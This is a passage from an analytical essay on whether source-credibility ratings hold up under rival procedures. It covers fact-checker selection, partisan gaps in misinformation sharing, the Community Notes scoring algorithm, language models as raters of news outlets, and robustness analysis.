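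Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found much the same division when they compared the Post and PolitiFact on false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true, but only moderately on how deceptive it was. During the debate over Lim's working paper, the journalism institute Poynter (2017) called rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and noted that editors' standards may drift over the years. If they do, the verdicts in a politician's five-year record don't all mean quite the same thing.

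### Which statements get checked

A tally of verdicts would not be a fair record even if every verdict were correct, because fact-checkers choose what to check. Haas, in *RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated*, describes learning to make that choice at PolitiFact and reports that organisations make it differently. How much their choices overlap also varies greatly. The Post had checked 77.4 percent of the Trump statements that PolitiFact checked, while Lim found an overlap of one in ten for the 2016 candidates. The gap between 28.65 and 10.95 percent in positive verdicts also seems to come mostly from selection, since Lee and colleagues found that Snopes put more effort into confirming true claims.

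Suppose two invented politicians each make 1,000 statements, of which 100 are false. Fact-checkers examine 50 of the false statements by each. They also examine 50 true statements by the first politician, but only 10 by the second, perhaps because reporters already distrust him and look only at his wilder remarks. Every verdict is correct. The first politician's record is 50 percent false and the second's is 83 percent false, although both in fact lied or erred equally often. In terms of odds (false statements divided by true ones):

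odds in the tally = real odds × (share of false statements checked / share of true statements checked)

As with incomplete lists of fake-news sites, a comparison is still correct if the fraction in brackets is the same for both politicians. Here it is 9 for the first politician and 45 for the second. A tally of verdicts doesn't provide these figures, because nobody has counted the unchecked statements.

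A source's track record can depend on which items a fact-checker chose to check. Switching fact-checkers tests for this only if the two choose differently. Giving both the same items at least separates disagreement about verdicts from differences in selection. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers each researched the same 207 articles. But Facebook's algorithms had flagged those articles for checking, so the verdicts are weak evidence of how reliable the articles' publishers usually are. Measuring that would require a random sample of each publisher's full output.

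### Comparisons that survive

Scoring both sources on the same claims is the best protection against a reversal like the Herald's. If the Herald gets more of those claims right than the Gazette, the Gazette can't be ahead in every class, however the claims are divided. The Gazette may still be better on some topics, so the result would support saying that the Herald is more accurate on these claims overall, but not that it is more accurate about medicine.

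Different papers seldom make exactly the same claims, so the next best option is to compare them class by class and apply the same mix of classes to both. A paper that does better in every class, under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, then stays ahead whatever mix the analyst chooses. This is better than comparing raw totals, though finer classes could still overturn the result, as splitting the hard claims did.

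Some comparisons don't depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a third invented source, C, had given each of the twenty true claims a probability of 0.9. That is higher than A's probability for every claim, so C beats A under every strictly proper rule and in every reference class drawn from those claims. C also beats B on both the Brier score (0.010 against 0.050) and the log score (0.105 against 0.355), where lower is better. But this ranking could change under another proper rule. A reader who accepts only claims given at least 0.95 would have accepted nineteen from B and none from C, and a rule that gave such readers enough weight would put B first.

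## Whether a partisan difference survives a change of raters

The rival procedures so far have differed in their scales, lists, thresholds and scoring rules, but a critic who suspects political bias usually objects to the people doing the rating. Several studies have found that conservatives in the United States share more low-quality news than liberals, and the links that Lasser's team counted for members of Congress fit that pattern. Most of these studies relied on fact-checkers, journalists or academics to judge which news was low-quality. If those people lean left, they may rate conservative outlets unfairly low, which could explain the difference.

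The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *More Evidence that Conservatives Are Not Unfairly Censored on Social Media*, quotes the Washington Post's version of the objection, which is that the gap could come from liberal fact-checkers or from a list of fake-news sites that contains too many conservative ones. Replacing the raters tests only the first explanation.

### Ratings from ordinary readers

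Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) used ordinary Americans as raters. In two experiments, with 1,010 and 970 people, participants said how familiar they were with each of 60 news sites and how much they trusted it. The sites included mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites, and sites that published blatantly false stories.

Pennycook and Rand weighted the two parties equally by averaging each site's mean score among Democrats and its mean score among Republicans, so a surplus of Democrats among the participants couldn't skew the result. These ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with professional fact-checkers' ratings, higher than any correlation between the expert sets that Lin's team compared. The mix of very good and very bad sites raised the correlation, as it did for the expert sets, but with one exception, every mainstream site also scored above every hyperpartisan and fake-news site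 in both experiments.

Weighting the parties equally doesn't mean they agree. Suppose Democrats give a newspaper 0.8 and a fake-news site 0.2, while Republicans give both 0.4. The balanced ratings average to 0.6 and 0.3, but the whole difference comes from the Democrats. In the real experiments, the gap was also larger among Democrats, mostly because Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less. Still, people across the political spectrum trusted mainstream outlets far more than the other two kinds.

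The fact-checkers' scores give some reason to doubt that they lean strongly left. In Lin's table, which appears to use the same ratings, the fact-checkers put the left-wing sites Common Dreams and Raw Story below Breitbart and Newsmax. Four sites are too few to settle the matter, but raters who favoured the left would be unlikely to put them in that order.

When Pennycook and Rand excluded the ratings of people who didn't know a site, the crowd became much worse at telling good sites from bad ones. People tend to distrust a site they have never heard of, and many fake-news sites are obscure. Those who do know such a site may be its regular readers. Suppose 90 percent of participants don't know an invented fake-news site and give it 0.2, while the 10 percent who know it give it 0.6. Its average is 0.24, but if only the people who know it are counted, it scores 0.6, the same as a newspaper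 that everyone knows and rates at 0.6.

According to Big Think, Facebook planned in 2018 to count only ratings from readers who were familiar with an outlet. Pennycook and Rand's result suggests that this would have discarded much of the useful information. It also means that crowd ratings partly measure how well known an outlet is. A careful small-town paper would probably get low ratings from people in other states, whatever their politics, and balancing the raters by party would not help it.

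### The suspended Twitter accounts

In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh, Pennycook, Rand and two co-authors used both kinds of rating to examine whether Twitter's more frequent suspension of conservatives was evidence of bias. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that JD Vance had attributed such disparities to political bias.

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) reports on a random sample of 9,000 Twitter users, drawn from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. The researchers recorded which news sites each person had linked to in the month before the election, and checked nine months later which accounts had been suspended. Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, or roughly 880 accounts against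 200.

The team judged the links using 60 sites, the 20 with the most traffic in each of the three categories. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the sites, and so did politically balanced groups of laypeople. Under both sets of ratings, the Trump group shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. The Trump group also shared more links to low-quality sites when only Republicans rated the sites, according to The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias*.

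Of the three sets of ratings, the Republican-only set best tests whether liberal raters explain the partisan difference. The balanced ratings correlate so closely with the fact-checkers' that they were unlikely to give a very different total, and half their weight still comes from Democrats. The difference appears even when only Republicans rate the sources, so liberal raters can't explain its direction in this sample.

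The charge against the list is harder to dismiss, because every panel rated the same 60 sites. Changing the raters could raise the score of a right-wing site wrongly grouped with the bad ones, if lay raters trusted it, but it couldn't add a low-quality left-wing site that was missing from the list, so links to that site wouldn't count. A fake-news list that covers one side's sites better than the other's has the same problem.

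The ratings also apply to whole sites, while the accusation is about the stories people share. A Breitbart report of a real court ruling counts the same as an invented story on the same site. Four times as many low-quality links means four times as many false stories only if the same proportion of those links is false on both sides. The figure is also a count of links, so it would rise if Trump supporters posted more links of every kind.

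The team also examined seven more datasets, from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments between 2016 and 2023, and some of this evidence doesn't depend on site ratings. In a survey covering 16 countries, which used single claims rather than whole websites, conservatives shared more false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did, as Tech Policy Press also reports. However, survey participants say what they would share from a set that researchers picked, so this evidence has its own selection problem.

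The study's conclusion about suspensions is narrower. Unequal suspensions alone don't prove bias, because a platform that enforces a neutral rule against misinformation will suspend more of a group that shares far more links to unreliable sites. Mosleh acknowledges that they don't disprove bias either. The Hill adds that the Trump accounts were more likely to be bots, which is another possible reason for the suspensions. Rand cautions that the users in the study don't represent Americans in general and that the main sample comes from one period.

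### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short corrections to posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate these Community Notes. The system doesn't need a list of sites or a panel of experts. Its builders told Asterisk, in *The Making of Community Notes*, that many people didn't want a tech or media company deciding what was misleading. Contributors need a verified phone number, at least six months of activity on X and a clean record under its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026).

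An early version of Community Notes, called Birdwatch, published a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful", so a large group with one viewpoint could get a note published on its own. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm that replaced this rule, which gives credit for agreement between people who usually disagree.

The algorithm has no data on anyone's party. It infers viewpoints from past ratings, and Meta, which has adopted a similar system, gives a simple example. Alex and Harshita both rate five notes on football videos helpful, and Maria rates all five unhelpful. Later, all three rate a new note helpful. Alex and Harshita usually agree, so Maria's agreement with them is the surprising part.

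The algorithm handles this by predicting every rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. Both are numbers on one scale, and their product is positive if they have the same sign, which is how the formula represents raters' tendency to like notes that match their views. The note's score is iₙ, its helpfulness after the formula has accounted for lenient raters and shared viewpoints.

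Two invented notes show the difference from ordinary voting. Suppose μ is 0.5, every rater is equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 for one camp and +1 for the other. Each note gets 20 ratings.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the −1 camp | 18 of 18 | 9 of 10 |
| Helpful ratings from the +1 camp | 0 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 90% |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | −0.5 | 0 |
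| Note's score, iₙ | 0 | 0.4 |

For Note A, the formula has to predict 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second. Viewpoint alone can produce both predictions (0.5 + 0.5 and 0.5 − 0.5), which leaves a score of zero. For Note B, both camps average 0.9, so viewpoint explains nothing and the 0.4 above the 0.5 baseline goes to the score. The old voting rule would have published both notes.

Nobody gives the algorithm these numbers for real notes. It finds the values that minimise the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty for large values:

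Σ [(r − r̂)² + 0.15(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)]

In this sum, r is the actual rating and r̂ is the predicted rating. The penalty on helpfulness and leniency is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness.

In the 2022 version, the full process had four steps:

1. Remove raters with fewer than 10 ratings and notes with fewer than 5.
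2. Fit the formula and give each note a provisional label. A score of at least 0.40 means helpful, and −0.08 or less means not helpful. Anything in between needs more ratings.
3. Remove raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66 percent of the time, along with people whose own notes had done badly.
4. Fit the formula again without them, and apply the same two thresholds.

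X has revised the system since, adding a filter for polarized notes and, in November 2025, piloting a new way of combining scores.

Several choices in this process resemble those that critics of fixed procedures point to. Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, say they preferred missing good notes to publishing bad ones because bad ones would endanger the community and the company's reputation. In Rudner's terms, they set their threshold according to how serious a mistake would be. Step 3 removed about half of the raters and kept those who tended to agree with the provisional result, so the final agreement is among raters the algorithm had already selected.

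In a December 2021 survey of Twitter users who weren't contributors, people who saw notes chosen by the new kind of algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84 percent rule reduced agreement by 22 percent. The team used this survey to pick the winning algorithm, so the 41 percent is probably too high. In a new survey in April 2022, the figure was 26 percent.

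The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, but their opinions of the notes did. Nearly 80 percent of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. So agreement between raters with different histories on Birdwatch didn't mean that the notes appealed equally to both parties, although the new algorithm improved Republicans' opinion of the notes by about 10 points and Democrats' by only 3.

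### Notes on Republicans' and Democrats' posts

If biased fact-checkers created the partisan gap, it should shrink or vanish in a system that fact-checkers don't run. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tested this on 218,382 proposed English-language notes, written between January 2023 and June 2024 on posts by 39,140 people whose party they could infer.

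| | On Republicans' posts | On Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.5 |
| Proposed notes later rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Number of helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

The third ratio is the product of the other two. Contributors proposed one and a half times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and those notes were one and a half times as likely to pass. Proposals alone are poor evidence, because partisans can propose notes on anything an opponent posts. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts in this period, and only 13 passed.

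Posts by Republicans received most of the helpful notes in every topic examined, from 63.7 percent on the economy to 81.9 percent on health.

Nobody on X has to state a party, so the team had to infer it. One method uses the political figures a person follows. Another uses a statistical model of who follows whom, which produces an ideology score from −2.5 to 2.5. Where these conflicted or one was missing, a language model read the person's recent posts, and the team kept only people whom two of the three methods placed in the same party. Using either of the first two methods alone changes the size of the gap:

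| How the team inferred party | Helpful notes on Republicans' posts for each one on Democrats' (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Agreement of two methods out of three | 2.3 (2.0 to 2.7) |
| Political figures followed | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.0) |
| Ideology score | 2.1 (1.8 to 2.5) |

Republicans' posts received more helpful notes than Democrats' posts under all three methods, but twice as many under only two of them. The ideology method counts people as Republican only if they score above 1, so someone at 0.8, on the conservative side of the scale, counts as a Democrat. The team based that cut-off on earlier results, and moving it towards zero could only raise the Republican count.

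The gap isn't explained by Republicans posting more. Renault and colleagues checked 474,394 random posts containing the word "the" and found that Democrats posted more than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought the company. But contributors mostly write notes on posts they come across, so if X showed Republicans' posts to more people, those posts could attract more notes without being wrong more often.

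The makeup of the contributors raises a similar doubt. Earlier research found that they tend to target posts from the other side, so a surplus of Democrats among them would produce extra notes on Republicans' posts. Renault and colleagues answer that the algorithm should weed out unfair notes, so if bias had produced the extra notes, notes on Republicans' posts would have passed at a lower rate, but they passed at a higher one.

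That is good evidence that the gap doesn't come from a large number of unfair notes, but the algorithm can only publish notes that someone has written. Suppose each party publishes 1,000 misleading posts, and contributors write sound notes on 230 of the Republican posts and 100 of the Democratic ones because fewer contributors look for Democrats' mistakes. All 330 notes deserve to pass, and the ratio is still 2.3. To explain the whole gap this way, a critic would have to show that a misleading post by a Republican is more than twice as likely to get a successful note as one by a Democrat.

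Part of that difference could come from how well people write the notes. If the people correcting Republicans wrote more neutrally or cited better sources than the people correcting Democrats, their notes would pass more often. X has allowed AI accounts to propose notes since 2025, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 15.8 percent of the AI accounts' political notes passed, compared with 5.7 percent of human ones. That ratio, about 2.8, is larger than the ratio of 1.5 between the two parties' posts, though skill may not explain all of it because the AI accounts also choose different posts.

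These results therefore counter the accusation that fact-checkers' opinions created the gap, without relying on a list of sites. But they don't show whether contributors scrutinize both parties equally. The study of suspended accounts did rely on a list, but its researchers counted every link to the 60 sites, whichever party had posted it. For both results to be spurious, the studies would need to have different faults that biased them in the same direction.

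### The notes that readers never see

Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree leaves most proposed notes unpublished. In Renault's data, 91 percent never reached helpful status. More recently, R Street Institute, a US think tank, examined 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 and found that X had published fewer than 10 percent of them by the end of that period.

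| Outcome | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Published as helpful | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Needs more ratings | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| No status yet | 7.4% | 8.2% |

Raters had rejected very few notes outright. Most notes remained in the third group, which contains both notes with too few ratings and notes that many people like, but mainly on one side. The polarization filter holds back the second kind even if most of their ratings are favourable.

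Polarization seems to be a larger obstacle for AI notes than the shortage of raters that R Street Institute stresses, judging by the institute's own figures. About 22,500 AI notes were waiting for more ratings, but the institute counts only 7,040 of them as under-reviewed. The other 15,500 or so, more than two-thirds, were held back by the requirement for agreement across sides. More raters would help those notes only if they came from the side that had not supported the notes and they liked them.

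Good notes go unpublished as well as bad ones. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), reviewed the 25 notes about the 2024 US election that received the most votes. They judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two. The ISD analysts are another panel of raters, though, and a critic who distrusts fact-checkers may distrust them too.

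They also collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. The posts had more than 111 million views in total. Five of them had a published note, and the median delay was 46 hours. Published notes appeared on just over 20 percent of 50 popular posts with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Trump in July 2024.

Missing notes are a bigger problem for political posts than slow ones. When notes did appear on these posts, the median delay was 13.2 hours, shorter than the 16.8 hours for other posts. But many contested claims never get a note. In ISD's sample, notes about conspiracy theories mostly dealt with fringe beliefs such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing, while false claims of a stolen election were less likely to get one.

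This could skew the partisan comparison, because the missing notes may not be spread evenly between the parties. The ratio of 2.3 is too low if raters can't agree on claims that the 2020 election was stolen, which Republicans mostly make, and too high if they can't agree on misleadingly edited footage of Trump, which his opponents have more reason to share. ISD found examples of both among the posts without notes, but 25 notes are too few to show which is more common.

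Users can also get a published note hidden by rating it unhelpful. An influencer with more than 100,000 followers urged them to vote down a note on his claim that Hurricane Milton was manufactured, and within an hour a surge of unhelpful ratings had removed it. Another influencer, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such appeals in 2024. Half of those posts no longer have a visible note, though de la Fuente and colleagues say the exact cause is hard to establish. If followers of one party's influencers do this more often, the count of helpful notes will understate that party's errors.

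### Influences that reach every rater

Agreement between opposed raters is most convincing when they reached it separately, but on Community Notes they often read the same sources. ISD cites a study by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, which found that fact-checkers were the third most cited source in notes, and that notes linking to them appeared 90 minutes sooner on average. AI accounts often cite Snopes and PolitiFact, along with news agencies such as Reuters. Another study states a related finding in its title, *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*.

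The professional fact-checkers whom X set aside therefore still influence the notes. If they examined Republicans' claims more often, contributors would have more evidence to use against Republicans and could write stronger notes with less work. Even if conservative raters approved every note on its merits, Republicans would still receive more of them. This doesn't make the notes wrong, and a conservative who accepts a fact-checker's evidence has done more than repeat it, but Community Notes is not a fully independent check on the fact-checkers.

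The lay ratings have a common influence too, familiarity, since Democrats and Republicans alike distrust sites they don't know. If low-quality conservative sites were more obscure than low-quality liberal ones, both parties would rate the conservative sites lower for that reason alone, so even using only Republicans' ratings wouldn't reveal the problem.

Mosleh and Rand's earlier *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* offers a partial check. It scored Twitter users by how many false statements PolitiFact had found from the politicians and other public figures they followed. Users with worse scores shared news from sites that both fact-checkers and balanced lay crowds rated as lower quality, and this held after the researchers adjusted for ideology. Lay trust therefore correlates with verdicts on specific statements, which familiarity alone wouldn't explain.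 However, those verdicts came from PolitiFact, a fact-checker that also chose which statements to check.

A more independent test would begin with a random sample of posts from each party, weighted by how many people saw them. Reviewers from both parties would then check each claim against original records, such as court files and official statistics, without seeing who had posted it. Contributors couldn't skew the sample by looking harder at one side, and reviewers wouldn't use a website's reputation to judge whether a post was true.

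## Language models as raters of news sources

An AI could collect dozens of ratings of a news source in minutes by asking several language models or putting many prompts to one model, whereas a panel of reviewers from both parties would need months to check a decent sample of posts. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) describes one such method, in which researchers turn the criteria of professional fact-checkers into a variety of prompts and combine a model's answers into a judgment of the outlet. Each pairing of a model with a prompt is a source-rating procedure, so an analyst could include hundreds of them and look for conclusions that hold under all of them. Their agreement supports a conclusion less if they were unlikely to disagree anyway.

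### Nine models and 7,523 websites

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave language models only the web addresses of news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if they had no information about it. Yang and Menczer took the sites from Lin's list and used Lin's combined score as the experts' rating. The final version of the study, from February 2025, covers nine models: OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in three sizes.

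The study measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the sites' ranks instead of their scores. It is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the correlation averaged 0.79 between two models and 0.50 between a model and the experts.

A figure of 0.50 is within the range that Lin's study found between pairs of expert sets, 0.32 to 0.86, though that study compared scores, not ranks. The models came from three competing companies, yet they agreed much more with one another than with the experts. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from their training data, and that the companies trained on much of the same text.

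In their hand check of 200 sites, they found a clear case of a shared mistake. The address aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, but five of the nine models identified it as the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org. An analyst who saw those five ratings agree would be seeing agreement about the wrong organisation. Common training data may not be the cause, because anyone guessing from the initials could make the same mistake.

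Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones made more errors. Keeping only the sites that all nine models rated therefore removes 59 percent of them, and less popular sites are more likely to be removed.

For the political test, Yang and Menczer classed 2,683 sites as left- or right-leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. They subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's and compared the two groups. With no special instructions, seven of the nine models significantly favoured left-leaning sites, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini. They then added a line to the prompt telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. Every model favoured right-leaning sites when told it was a Republican, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites when told they were Democrats. When told they were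 Independents, five models showed no significant lean and four still leaned left.

Because the test subtracts expert ratings, a model that copied the experts exactly would score zero even if the experts were unfair to conservative sites. Any lean the test finds is in addition to whatever lean the experts have.

### Ratings from the name alone

In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave their models more information by including the text of each site's homepage. They asked Deepseek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2 to label 2,286 English-language sites as reliable or unreliable.

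The models identified 85 to 97 percent of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on the sites it considers reliable, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. The models agreed with MBFC on more than 90 percent of the sites at either end of its scale. In the middle category, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the sites unreliable, while Gemini divided them more evenly. Human experts show much the same pattern.

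Among sites that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning sites more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. This supports Yang and Menczer's finding with a different method, although three of the six models appear in both studies.

When Loru's team replaced the homepage with the bare web address, the ratings became only slightly less accurate. On the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts both false alarms and missed cases, Gemini fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.77. The team argues that the models rely on learned associations and don't evaluate the page. The result doesn't prove this, since an experienced librarian could also sort newspapers fairly well by name. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to create different rating procedures by writing different prompts. A prompt about corrections and a prompt about ownership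 may both elicit the outlet's general reputation, so the analyst may be measuring the same thing twice.

The team also had 50 Italians and AI agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same steps for 31 Italian news sites. Each rater picked five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The agents identified all the unreliable sites but rejected about 80 percent of those that people called reliable. The people's verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The small number of verdicts per site may explain why these people did worse than the lay crowds in Pennycook and Rand's experiments, which matched fact-checkers well. Each person here judged six sites, so each site got about ten verdicts, while those crowds had about a thousand members and averaging their ratings smoothed out individual mistakes.

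### Many prompts, few differences

In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) put 22,560 systematically varied prompts about 27 American and 20 German outlets to Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B.

The total is less impressive once factored:

47 outlets × 2 qualities × 2 scales × 2 wordings × 2 languages × 3 models × 10 repeats = 22,560

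The models rated outlets on credibility and political bias, and the repeats used identical prompts. Each model therefore answered only four different prompts about the credibility of one outlet on one scale: "rate this outlet" and "give me your opinion on it", each in English and in German.

The choice of model affected the answers' consistency and accuracy most, while wording and language made little difference. Mixtral gave its most common answer 98 percent of the time, Llama 95 percent and GPT-OSS 87 percent.

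Rewording a prompt mostly adds near-copies to the admitted procedures, which can distort any rule that counts the share of procedures supporting a conclusion. But assigning the model a political party changed the ratings in every model that Yang and Menczer tested. An analyst can get near-unanimity by rewording one neutral question, or disagreement by assigning partisan roles, so the share of prompts that supports a conclusion partly depends on which prompts the analyst chose to write.

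Wenzel Neves and colleagues also compared the models with MBFC and with surveys of the public. These are the rank correlations for the credibility of the American outlets:

| | MBFC | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| MBFC | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

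The models' ratings are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', but so are MBFC's. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models may appear to lean left simply because they are close to expert opinion.

In the table, the correlation between Mixtral and Independents is 0.08. If Mixtral had put the 27 outlets in a single order, it would have to be at least 0.30, because the correlation is 0.84 between Mixtral and MBFC and 0.77 between MBFC and Independents. Mixtral used MBFC's scale of factual reporting for one comparison and the survey's scale of trust for the other, so changing the scale may have reordered the outlets considerably. If so, what a model is asked about matters far more than how the question is worded, and the 22,560 prompts hardly varied what was asked.

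The models' ratings were also more spread out than MBFC's. If the models in Yang and Menczer's study stretched the scale in the same way, giving 0.9 where experts gave 0.8 and 0.3 where they gave 0.4, subtracting the experts' ratings would make the models appear to favour whichever side the experts rated higher. The experts rated left-leaning sources higher in that dataset, so stretching could account for part of the models' default lean. The swings between partisan roles are much harder to explain this way.

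Language models' ratings may correlate highly with MBFC's partly because the models memorized MBFC's ratings. GPT-OSS named MBFC or AllSides, the source of one of the surveys, in 1.8 percent of its explanations, and Llama did so in 0.04 percent, but a model can repeat a rating without naming its source. Adding a language model to a panel of experts may therefore count MBFC's opinion twice, as Science Feedback's average does.

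Developers have since released newer models than those in all three studies. *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026) tested 13 models that were current in December 2025, but on a related task, marking up the sources quoted within articles. A better model may not be a better judge of outlets. Yang and Menczer found no steady improvement with size, and the older GPT-3.5 had the same correlation with experts (0.50) as the average of their nine models. A model that searches the web might rely less on memory, but models that read the same encyclopedia entry about a newspaper would still share that entry's mistakes.

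### What ten ratings are worth

Averaging can't remove a bias that every rater shares, as Lin and colleagues conceded, but raters often share only part of their errors. Suppose each of n raters makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. The error in their average then has a variance of:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m fully independent raters the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

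m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 10 raters are worth | 100 raters are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.79 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Raters whose errors have a correlation of r are worth at most 1/r independent raters, however many are added. Two raters with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 1.7 independent ones, which is more than a thousand raters with a correlation of 0.79 are worth. An analyst with a little money left would do better to hire one reviewer who works from court records than to query another ninety models.

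It would be wrong, however, to put Yang and Menczer's 0.79 straight into the formula. That figure is the correlation between ratings, and good raters agree partly because they are right. Two perfect raters would have a correlation of 1 and no errors at all. If a is each model's correlation with the truth, then:

correlation between ratings = a² + (1 − a²)r

The a² is the agreement that comes from tracking the truth, and the rest comes from shared error. With the left side fixed at 0.79, the worth of ten models depends on how good they are:

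| Each model's correlation with the truth | Implied correlation between errors | Ten models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| 0.89 | 0 | 10 |

If the experts were always right, the top row would apply, because 0.50 is the models' correlation with the experts. Experts make mistakes, so the models' correlation with the truth could be higher than that. But the bottom row would apply only if the models had a correlation of 0.89 with the truth and the experts only about 0.56 (since 0.89 × 0.56 = 0.50, if the experts' errors are unrelated to the models'). It would be surprising if models that learned about newspapers largely from what people had written were so much better than professional raters. And if the models picked up some of the experts' errors, the 0.50 is inflated and the correct row is higher up the table. It seems fair to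 guess that ten models of that generation are worth between one and two independent raters.

### Whether robustness confirms anything

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether agreement of this kind is evidence. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) trace the dispute in *Robustness analysis*, starting with Levins's line about independent lies. In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people assume on thin evidence that their methods are independent. In 1993 Orzack and Sober argued against Levins that rival models of one system can't be logically independent, because if one is true the others are false. They also raised the possibility that "robustness simply reflects something common among the frameworks" and nothing about the world.

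If the analyst knew that one of the models was correct, any conclusion that followed from all of them would be correct too. Usually nobody knows this, and nine language models may all be wrong about a newspaper, just as twenty-five quality scales may all be wrong about heparin trials.

Orzack and Sober also objected that deriving a result again collects no new data. In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2006) summarises their charge as the claim that the method is a nonempirical form of confirmation, effective only in unusual circumstances, and replies with a new account of the method. The charge fits changing the weights on the Courier's three marks, which adds no facts about the Courier, better than it fits having a second team check the paper's articles, which does add facts.

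Jonah Schupbach proposed in 2018 that a new method is useful if it could have exposed a rival explanation for the agreement so far, and that counting methods or asking whether they are independent misses this. Harris (2025) illustrates Schupbach's account with Brownian motion in *Robustness Reexamined*. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Einstein later attributed the motion to collisions with molecules, but it might also have come from a sexual drive in the pollen. Watching more pollen would not have helped, because both explanations predict that it moves. Inorganic dust also moved, which only Einstein's explanation predicts.

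The same reasoning applies to the invented Ledger. Suppose nine language models rate it poorly, and an analyst thinks it equally likely that the paper is unreliable or that it is sound but has an undeserved bad reputation in the models' training data. A tenth model trained on similar text would probably rate it poorly in either case, so its rating leaves the odds at 50–50. Now suppose reviewers check the Ledger's articles against original records with the paper's name removed. If they have a 90 percent chance of rating it poorly when it is unreliable and a 20 percent chance when it is sound, a poor rating raises the probability that the paper is unreliable to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent. Loru's homepages did not provide this kind of test because a homepage normally carries the outlet's name.

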